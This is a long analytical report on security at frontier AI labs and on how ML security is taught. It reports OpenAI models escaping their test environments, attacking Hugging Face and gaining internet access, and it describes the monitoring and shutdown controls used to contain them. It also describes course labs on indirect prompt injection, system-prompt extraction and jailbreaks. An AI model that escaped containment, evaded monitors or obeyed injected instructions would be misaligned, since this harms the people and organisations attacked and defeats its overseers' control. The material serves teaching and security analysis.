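The companies mostly publish security goals. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard with more than 100 measures, including limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for sensitive access. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted Anthropic. This goal is roughly RAND's level 3, with weaker protection against insiders.

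The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's security levels directly and recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It warned that one company's precautions would be worth much less if other developers did not take them too.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the laboratories' policies and finds that they commonly include commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. These commitments show what a laboratory's leaders say matters, which is weaker evidence than what its staff do.

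### Open research and closed doors

When machine-learning researchers share code and the results of failed experiments, their colleagues don't have to repeat the work. Reuters reported that the comparatively open practices at OpenAI and Anthropic also help them recruit and encourage creative work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

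The habit causes trouble once the research becomes valuable to competitors and foreign governments. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder was not thought to have reached training data, algorithms or customer data. But the intruder did get details of the company's technology, and staff conversations can reveal research methods.

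OpenAI also kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository for many projects. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). They also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

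In July 2025, a named former engineer, French-Owen, gave a similar account, calling OpenAI's central code repository "a bit of a dumping ground" and comparing the company to Facebook in its early years, when it valued speed over stability. According to Dataconomy (2025), French-Owen was describing crashes and delays rather than break-ins, and said senior engineering managers were working on improvements. Still, untidy code is harder to secure, because fewer people understand what each part can access.

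The monorepo's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Developers also give agents broad, lasting access to code, which gives attackers another way in. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, September 2026) reported that researchers from the security start-up Hacktron had reached OpenAI's monorepo in less than 72 hours. They started with a flaw in a public forum, got in through employees' accounts, and proposed one harmless change to the code to prove their access. They stopped without reading the source code.

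Plumb's article recommends separating what a coding agent can read from what it can change. OpenAI could let an agent read widely but require a person to approve its changes. This would help protect the training systems, but not research methods, which a spy could steal just by reading them.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The people who spoke to Reuters said staff had begun raising security concerns before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Staff told senior leaders and the board that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

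Three of the five also described a problem with the tools OpenAI used to test its models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that researchers changed these tools without always going through a regular security review. Microsoft's SDL was designed to prevent this kind of gap. A testing tool can give an intruder a way in, even though researchers may not think of it as a product.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition was so intense. Freelancers and small companies make a similar complaint about deadlines. OpenAI has far more money to hire security staff, but hiring them doesn't make up for the weeks a rival gains while a team waits for a review.

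On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the events of July 2026 to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the report.

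OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes during testing.

OpenAI's technical report supports part of the employees' account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. These signs appeared in the tests, so they are separate evidence from the emails.

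Independent security researchers also told The New York Times that OpenAI had at first ignored their warnings. They had found flaws that let them view employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs. Wiz had similar trouble getting replies from AI start-ups that leaked keys, but OpenAI is much larger and pays people to report flaws.

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In the court filing, prosecutors also allege that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charges are unproven, but they describe the kind of insider that employees had worried about, using a tool that OpenAI had built to make information easy for staff to find. Even if true, they do not show that wide access to the code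 made the alleged spying possible.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was among the most targeted in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI itself did find the recording device.

OpenAI also responded to some of the details, saying that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contained only some of its code and no model weights. It said it had restricted access to sensitive research and now reviewed its internal tools regularly. In response to The New York Times, it said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t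 doing enough about security* (2026).

If OpenAI is right about the weights, the Reuters report is more about research methods than stolen models, so it is not evidence of where the company falls on RAND's scale. The replies also do not contradict the employees' account of the past, because a company could have neglected its tools in 2023 and still truthfully say that it reviews them now.

OpenAI had written policies before the July incident. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommended safeguards, senior management could accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covered security risks and incident response, to show how it would meet new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). But the framework's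 risk process applied to models that the company had released and only in some cases to models in use inside the company, and the July incident happened during internal testing.

The company's actions after July required a greater sacrifice than these documents did. In August it tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model gets rewards for good results (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

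That month the executive Thibault Sottiaux also reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI says that 25% of its product engineers took part in a security sprint, a short period spent finding and fixing weaknesses. These are probably two descriptions of the same effort, though a reassignment could last years longer than a sprint. Neither figure is a count of permanent security staff.

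In November OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. It also raised the top reward for outsiders who report flaws to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Higher rewards may attract more reports, but they do not fix what the researchers who spoke to The New York Times had complained about, which was how OpenAI first responded.

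The fullest official account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises its three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, it trains without live internet access, and OpenAI looks for gaps in the barriers by having teams of models try to escape.

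Monitoring software tracks everything the most capable research models do. If a model reaches the internet, the software pauses the work and alerts security staff. A separate system, the Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the Control Room fails, the output also stops, which is a secure default.

OpenAI used its new powers in September, when monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

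Most of these measures are designed to contain models rather than stop spies, though some do both. For example, blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder for a model to escape and for a thief to copy the weights. But a system that monitors models may not detect an employee reading documents about another team's project.

### Anthropic and the other laboratories

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

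Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than OpenAI's pauses in August and September, each of which followed a failure. But smaller experiments at Anthropic continued during the delay, and Amodei's announcement does not show how much of the time went to security. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look careful, since both it and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters.

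Antonelli (2026), in *Funcionários da OpenAI alertaram por anos sobre falhas de segurança nos sistemas*, mentions cases of improper access and intrusions at Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI.

In the best-documented case at Google, US prosecutors charged an engineer in March 2024 with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The engineer had uploaded the files to a personal account over about a year, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Google had rebuilt much of its security after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009. The case shows that even a company with long experience of state spies can miss a trusted employee who copies documents slowly.

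Meta's best-known leak happened after the company gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta published the weights of later Llama models itself. The leak shows how hard it is to control weights after sending them to outsiders, but it is weak evidence about security inside Meta.

Many Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, so thieves have less to gain from stealing them. These laboratories still have to protect user data, and DeepSeek left user data in an open database. No equivalent of the Reuters report exists for any Chinese laboratory. The lack of one does not prove that these laboratories are safer, because Chinese employees may face greater risks than Americans do when they talk to foreign journalists.

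### Who is telling the truth?

The anonymous sources and OpenAI both have reasons to give a one-sided account. People who contact a journalist are more likely to be dissatisfied, and former employees may not know what has changed since they left. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares, so it has an interest in reassuring investors. Neither side can publish the details that would settle the matter, because a full description of the weaknesses would also help attackers.

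Some of the Reuters claims are better supported than others. All five people described the broad access to code, three described the missing reviews of testing tools, and only one gave the figure for reassigned engineers. The claim about access is fairly well supported because French-Owen has publicly described the repository and OpenAI has confirmed that the monorepo exists. The belief that management cared more about competition is an interpretation, though DePue has said much the same under his own name.

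The New York Times had better evidence for its main point, because its reporters saw the emails. The claim that nothing changed afterwards still depends on the account of the workers who sent them. The two newspapers may also have shared sources, so their reports may not be independent.

An earlier dispute over OpenAI's security was not clearly resolved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, criticised the company's security in 2024 and drew attention to the intruder in the staff forum. OpenAI had told its staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023 but had not told the public, on the grounds that no customer data had been stolen. It rejected his description, and its head of security replied that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT, according to CryptoSlate. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information and for political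 reasons. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that the researchers had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)), and both accounts could be accurate.

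As the case illustrates, rules that stop employees from sharing research with spies can also stop them from showing outsiders that something is wrong. Dividing projects into closed groups also leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake. A laboratory that becomes more secretive therefore needs a safe way for staff to report problems.

OpenAI has begun to let employees propose that it disclose a safety incident to the public. Disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. But that group consists of company leaders, some of whom may have made the decision the employee objects to.

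Outside assessors could be more independent. On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations, including METR, would work on its premises and evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists discussions with employees, a process for resolving disputes and rules on publication. Assessors with this access could check whether OpenAI now monitors its tests properly, which the two employees had complained it did not do. Their stated task does not obviously include checking who can read the company's code.

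### Can a security team replace a security culture?

A large security team can protect a laboratory whose researchers rarely think about security. The team can limit outgoing data, restrict access to the weights and build systems that stop a runaway training job. If these controls are on by default, they work even when researchers forget about them. At a laboratory that hires quickly, default controls are more dependable than expecting every newcomer to be careful.

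However, the team can protect only what it knows about. Researchers create new tools and share new documents every day, and they decide whether to tell the team. Three of Reuters' sources said researchers changed testing tools without a security review. If they are right, hiring more reviewers would have helped only if researchers had also been required or persuaded to ask for a review.

Managers also have to give the team enough authority to delay a release. The two OpenAI employees understood the danger and reported it, so the culture worked at their level, but by their account executives put the release date ahead of the warning. Mink and colleagues found that ordinary companies often had nobody responsible for defending their models. OpenAI, by contrast, had people, frameworks and committees with that responsibility.

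Competition makes this harder for any one laboratory to change because, if DePue is right, a company that slows down for security loses ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require all developers of the most capable models to secure the systems they control. A common rule would reduce this disadvantage, but it would also let OpenAI present its own problem as one the whole industry shares.

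OpenAI's sprint resembles Microsoft's security pause of 2002, which did not lead to a formal development process until about 2004. OpenAI has introduced reviews between stages, but in September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described full safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) as an "aspirational north star". It is too early to tell whether its engineers will keep their new habits after they return to building products.

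The September pause is the most encouraging evidence so far, because OpenAI stopped valuable internal work for 11 days. But monitoring software had flagged the problem, and OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny after July. A harder test would be an employee's warning, shortly before an important release, about a problem that no monitor had detected.

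## What happens when security is taught to machine-learning students?

Students who attack a machine-learning (ML) system in class are more inclined to connect ML with security afterward, at least on the same day. There is much less evidence that they later build safer systems. A student can complete an ML course that follows the main international guidelines without any lessons on protecting a model.

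### Is security in the curriculum?

About once a decade, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish guidelines for undergraduate computer science degrees. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence joined them for the latest edition, ACM's *CS2023* (2024). ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) divides the topics into a core that every graduate must know, a second list recommended for more in-depth study, and optional topics.

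The table shows where the guidelines place topics that matter for deployed models. It draws on the two relevant chapters, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and *Security (SEC)*.

| Topic | Status in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Threat models, basic access control, SQL injection | Required, under security |
| Secure use of other people's software, incident handling | In-depth study of security |
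| Security and trust in ML systems | In-depth study of security |
| Adversarial training | Optional, under machine learning |
| Poisoning, membership inference, model stealing | Not named |

The required and in-depth topics in machine learning include nothing about protecting a model. Students learn to clean data, recognise overfitting and test a model's accuracy, and they study bias, fairness and privacy. None of the 44 hours in the suggested ML course come from the security chapter. A suggested data science course includes two hours on data security, mainly about personal information.

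The security chapter requires every student to learn how AI affects security, but only as a tool for attackers and defenders. Its in-depth list includes an item on the security risks of building and running ML systems. That item gives four examples, none of which is an attack: bias in algorithms, bias in two kinds of data, and copyright violation.

Eaton and Epstein served on the committee that wrote the AI chapter, and *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (2024) describes the pressures the committee faced. The guidelines had to last about ten years and be short enough for small colleges to follow. AI received 16 of the 270 required hours, up from none in the 2013 edition. Any hour spent on security would have had to replace another topic or lengthen the list of requirements.

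But the committee did include social and ethical questions. ACM recommends teaching these alongside the technical methods instead of in a separate session, so that students consider the consequences of a method while they learn it. The same argument applies to security. A lecturer who explains how to save a trained model could mention in the same lesson that loading some file formats can run code.

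These guidelines set a minimum, and many lecturers probably teach more. They also cover only computer science degrees, but some practitioners studied statistics or other subjects and may never have taken a security course. Still, the gap is consistent with Boenisch and colleagues' survey, in which only 30% of respondents had learned about ML security at university.

The United States also has an official description of the skills that cybersecurity work requires, called the NICE Framework. It groups knowledge and skills that can apply to several jobs into "competency areas" (NIST, 2024), one of which is AI Security. CISA describes this area as covering protecting AI from cyberattacks, keeping it contained where people use it, and reducing the threat from malicious AI or malicious users. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) updated the area in December 2025.

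Unlike the ACM guidelines, the NICE Framework treats AI security as a distinct skill. But it is written for the cybersecurity workforce, so ML students have little reason to read it. If only security courses adopt its material, graduates may repeat the division between data scientists and security staff that Mink and colleagues found in the workplace.

### A survey of 12 professionals

Kakkad and colleagues argue that ML courses should include security, and they ran two studies to support this. The first was a ten-minute online survey of professionals, whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a Carnegie Mellon University alumni message board. Twenty-four people responded and 12 qualified. Each received $5.

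The team concluded that people with a background in security were more concerned about adversarial machine learning (AML), while a background in ML made no difference. They measured concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning. This is a loose measure because a person can consider security highly relevant without being worried. The table groups the answers by whether people had studied security.

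| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but not interdependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had studied security | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Had not studied security | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The team used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, to check whether the two rows differed by more than chance. If studying security had no effect on the answers, all 792 ways of choosing which seven of the 12 people studied it would be equally likely. Of these, 28 produce exactly the table above, a probability of 28 / 792, or 0.035.

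The test then requires another step. Because it measures how often chance would produce a result at least this unusual, it must also count every other table that is equally or less likely. That brings the number of arrangements to 57:

p = 57 / 792 = 0.072

That is above 0.05, the conventional limit for significance. Kakkad and colleagues stopped at 0.035 and reported a correlation. The same mistake affects all six of their comparisons. The next table compares their published figures with the results of the full test on the counts in their appendix.

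| Background | Published figure | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Work experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Work experience in ML | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Education in ML | 0.056 | 0.07 |

None of the six relationships is significant. A single significant result would have been weak evidence, because six independent tests have up to a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even when there are no real relationships.

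The published table and the text both report that privacy education correlated with concern and work experience did not. They can seem to contradict each other because the table identifies the questions only by number. However, the 0.001 printed for privacy education is an arithmetic error, since the team's own formula gives 0.177.

The answers also fit poorly with the paper's conclusion. Only one of the seven people who had studied security chose the highest rating, compared with three of the five who had not. Among people who had studied ML, three of four chose it, compared with one of the eight others. The ML figures are less certain because the appendix labels their table with the wrong question number and counts one fewer person than the main text. With only 12 people, either pattern could be due to chance.

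The survey is more useful for showing how these professionals learn. Seven of the 12 kept up with security threats to ML, mostly through social media, though some read blogs or took online courses. One followed research papers from a conference on trustworthy machine learning. When asked how companies should protect their models, several suggested technical training for ML engineers.

### Fifteen students and a bakery chatbot

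In capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), players break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden token, the flag. CTFs are popular in cybersecurity education, but none of the 12 mentioned them. Kakkad and colleagues therefore built two CTF challenges for the teaching site picoCTF and tried them on students at Carnegie Mellon.

In both challenges, the player is a spy bribed by one bakery to infiltrate another and steal a cookie recipe. In the first, the player trains a text classifier to sort sentences into six product categories. The classifier starts with no data and retrains after every sentence the player types. The flag appears when its confidence on each of the six test sentences reaches 80%. The challenge shows how a model learns from its users, but it doesn't require the player to attack anything.

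The second challenge is a poisoning attack. The bakery now has a chatbot that takes orders and learns from its conversations. The player knows the training data and must send messages that make the chatbot mistake the best-selling cookie for another product, so customers can no longer order it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a similar weakness.

The 15 students each spent an hour on the study, with 15 minutes for each challenge, and received $50. Twelve solved the first challenge. Nobody solved the second, although about half the students said they had enough time for it.

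Before and after playing, the students rated their agreement with four statements. Afterwards, more of them thought CTFs were a good way to learn non-security subjects such as ML, and more disagreed that ML and security are unrelated. Their interest in ML stayed the same, and their enthusiasm for CTFs as a way to learn security fell slightly.

Kakkad and colleagues conclude that CTFs are effective at engaging interest in threats to ML. The results are consistent with that, but these students were easy to interest because the poster asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts". Ten of the 15 specialised in information security and only two in AI. Students who chose ML because they like statistics might react differently to a CTF.

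The study also provides little evidence about learning. The students took no knowledge test, and no comparison group read a chapter or attended a lecture instead. Nobody completed the poisoning attack, so mastering one cannot explain the change in opinion. Students may simply have realised what the researchers hoped to hear. A claimed link between students' degree subjects and their liking for CTFs depends on the same incomplete version of Fisher's test, and the full test raises the p-value from 0.006 to about 0.07.

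The study does show a gap in what the available games teach. Nine of the students had learned about website attacks from CTF platforms, and nine had learned about cryptography, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The team recommends more ML challenges, in three stages. Beginners would learn how models work, intermediate players would carry out poisoning attacks, and advanced players would explore defences. That order would have suited these students better, because they went straight from training a classifier to an attack that none of them could finish.

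More broadly, they want universities and companies to provide formal training so that professionals don't have to rely on social media. They also recommend filtering training data, applying standard security principles and access controls to ML systems, training models on adversarial examples, and involving security engineers and policymakers in decisions. Most of this is sensible, but it comes from the participants' opinions and earlier research, not from a test of what works.

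### Separate courses, single lessons and open textbooks

A separate course gives lecturers the most time to cover security. Dartmouth's *COSC 189.40 Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning* is a seminar in which students read and discuss research on evasion, poisoning, model stealing and membership inference. At Toronto Metropolitan University, a course on secure machine learning spends weeks 4 to 8 on differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a model or statistic reveals about any one person. Weeks 9 to 12 cover attacks on models and ways to make models more robust.

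Carnegie Mellon's graduate course *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) was more practical. Students built ML systems, attacked them through evasion and poisoning, and then defended them. This training is closer to what practitioners need, because an engineer who has attacked their own model can see which inputs an outsider controls.

Separate security courses mostly reach students who already care about security. They can also produce experts who can prove that a model resists small changes to an image but have never set up a login for a model. Microsoft's security staff made a similar complaint about computer science graduates in 2005.

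A security lesson in an ordinary ML course reaches every student in the course. *UKP-SQuARE* (2023), which describes an online tool for teaching question-answering systems, proposes a lesson on adversarial attacks. Students would read about the methods at home, then edit questions by hand in class to trick a model into answering incorrectly and compare their attacks with automated ones. The exercise needs little extra preparation because students attack the same kind of model they are already studying.

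Security courses can add ML in much the same way. *AI assisted Malware Analysis* (2020) describes a course in which students build malware detectors in the early labs, then in a later lab create files that evade their own detectors and retrain the detectors on those files. This teaches future security staff how models fail, which should help them talk to data scientists, but it doesn't help data scientists who never take the course.

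Open textbooks make either approach cheaper. *Winning the battle for secure ML* (Maaroof, 2025) covers the whole life of a model, from data collection to use, at college and undergraduate level. Maaroof calls it the first open-source textbook devoted entirely to ML security. Its *Reference List* (eCampusOntario) consists almost entirely of research papers on attacks and defences, with very little on conventional security. Mink and colleagues found that practitioners struggle with such papers, so a textbook that explains them is useful. A lecturer would still need other material on passwords, network access and patching.

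MLSysBook's *Security & Privacy* is instead one chapter of a general open textbook on engineering ML systems, so students who use the book to learn how to run models efficiently will also find material on protecting them. The chapter applies both established security principles and model-specific defences to ML systems.

The New Jersey Institute of Technology is working with Rutgers and Temple universities on more materials for teaching students how to secure AI systems against adversarial attacks. The National Science Foundation is funding the $127,000 project.

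### A course in which students attack language-model applications

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University ran twice in 2024. Its main purpose is to teach students to use language models for security work, such as analysing malware. Students first build applications around language models and then learn to break them.

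In one lab, students start with an assistant that answers questions about a database. It can run any database command, so a user can delete a whole table by asking in plain English, or by adding a command after someone's username. Students then work with a safer version that can run only one fixed query and accepts only usernames made of letters and digits, which blocks both attacks. The fix is in the code around the model, so it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

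Another lab demonstrates indirect prompt injection on an assistant with two tools, one that searches documents and one that runs commands on the computer. A document about the Pokémon Bulbasaur contains a command written in the format the application uses to call its tools. When someone asks about Bulbasaur's abilities, the assistant retrieves the document and runs the command, which downloads the university's home page. It then lists the abilities as Growl, Tackle and Curl, which is the name of the download program.

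Students also practise extracting an application's hidden instructions and getting models to ignore their safety rules. In a later lab, they receive login code that stores passwords in plain text and ask a language model to rewrite it with a secure method.

This course comes closest to addressing the problems developers now face when they build on language models. Its labs teach conventional security principles, such as checking inputs and limiting permissions, by letting students see attacks work. The slides, labs, code and recorded lectures are all public, so another university could adopt them without designing a course from scratch.

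Feng and Baker-Robinson describe what they taught but report no data on what students learned. In the password lab, students fix the code because the assignment requires it, so the lab does not show whether they would do so unprompted.

### A one-term deployment exercise

An ML course could teach more of the neglected material by having students deploy a model and keep it running. For example, teams of four could build the insurer's fraud model from made-up insurance claims. They would train and test it as usual, and the table shows the security work they would add over 12 weeks.

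| Weeks | Task | What the instructor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write a threat model for the whole system | Does it include dishonest customers with valid accounts? |
| 3–4 | Load a shared model and save a new one safely | Did planted code in the shared file run? |
| 5–7 | Put the model online with access controls | Can another team get in, or find a key in the code? |
| 8–9 | Add logging and alerts | Can the team trace a prediction to an account and a model version? |
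| 10–12 | Respond to a staged incident | How quickly did the team notice, and what did it do first? |

For the threat model, each team would draw the path from a customer's claim to a payment and mark every point where an outsider can change something. The team would then choose which threats to address and justify ignoring the rest. That justification should count toward the grade, because many published attacks don't apply to a given system, and students should learn to dismiss an attack for better reasons than "nobody would bother".

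In week 3, the instructor would hand out a pretrained model in a pickle-based file that also contains a harmless command, perhaps one that prints a message. Teams that load the file without restrictions would see the message before the model makes any predictions. Teams that use PyTorch's safer setting, which rejects the command, would get an error. Every team would then receive a clean copy of the model, save its weights in the safetensors format, and record where the original came from. The exercise should take place on isolated machines.

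The access controls would include a login, a limit on queries and separate permissions for customers, investigators and developers. Teams would keep passwords and keys out of their shared code, then try to break into one another's systems under agreed rules. They would also run a short scan from outside the university's network to see which parts of their systems a stranger can reach.

A log of every claim could itself leak personal data, so a team might log the account, time, model version and score, and keep the claim's details in the protected database. It would also set an alert for an account that submits many nearly identical claims.

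The incident would come without warning. A teaching assistant might publish one team's key, or submit a series of small claims to learn which ones the model approves. The team would have to cut off access, work out what the intruder did, restore a safe version of the model and write a one-page report for the insurer's managers. Trying to write the report would show the team if its logs were poor.

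Little of this is new to computer science departments. Under the ACM guidelines, every graduate should be able to create a threat model and understand access control, and incident handling is recommended for students who specialise in security. An ML lecturer could ask a colleague from the security group to teach two or three sessions. The main drawback is the time required, because staff would have to set up the attacks and students would probably have to drop another assignment.

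### Does training change what people do?

One argument for teaching security is that people can't choose a safe file format if they don't know that an unsafe one exists, and they won't learn from a secure default who might want to cheat their model. Mink and colleagues found misconceptions that took a detailed discussion to correct. A lecturer has time for such a discussion, which wouldn't fit in a warning message.

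However, a student can enjoy a security class, pass the exam and still deploy a model without a login six months later. The closest controlled evidence comes from ordinary programming and suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough. In the password experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, some students who understood secure storage didn't use it unless prompted. Bappy and colleagues' study of coding assistants found a similar gap between knowledge and practice among professional developers.

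The password experiments tested a reminder, not a course. Microsoft's compulsory training is closer to a large-scale test of teaching, but it began alongside threat modelling, security advisers and release reviews, which could explain any improvement in the company's software. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners who had taken a course on AML reported more security measures, but people who care about security may be more likely to choose such a course.

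Studies of CTFs mostly report how students felt. Kakkad and colleagues cite a challenge-based course that students found hard, though most said they had learned something new. They also cite two studies in which competitive games increased interest in cybersecurity. Interest matters because it may lead students to take another course or apply for a security job, but it is still far from a habit of working securely.

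The research grant database Grantome lists an American project to test whether students benefit from learning about threat modelling earlier and returning to it throughout their degree. According to the project's summary, students usually learn the subject late, in advanced courses that not all of them choose. If earlier and repeated teaching works better, one guest lecture in an ML course will not be enough.

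A randomised trial would be a stronger test for ML. All the students would do the same deployment project, but only half, chosen at random, would get the security tasks. Six months later, researchers would hire all of them to put a different model online for what looked like an ordinary client, with instructions that didn't mention security. Assessors who didn't know which students had received the training would check whether each deployment required a login, used safe file formats, kept its keys private and produced usable logs. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards, as in other studies of this kind.

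Such a trial would need far more than 15 students. Suppose 20% of untrained students would deploy the model safely and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. If a and b are the two proportions, the approximate number of students needed in each group is:

n = 8 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)² = 8 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 80

The researchers would need 160 students to complete the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. They would have to enroll more than that because some would drop out. They would need still more if they assigned whole classes instead of individuals, since students in one class tend to learn the same habits.

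The trial could also compare the effects of teaching and secure defaults. Half of each group would get a toolkit that requires a login and refuses unsafe files unless the user changes the settings, and the other half would get one that leaves both choices to the user. If the safer toolkit protected untrained students as well as trained ones, lecturers could spend less time on settings and more on decisions that no toolkit can make, such as how many queries a customer needs and when to take a model offline.
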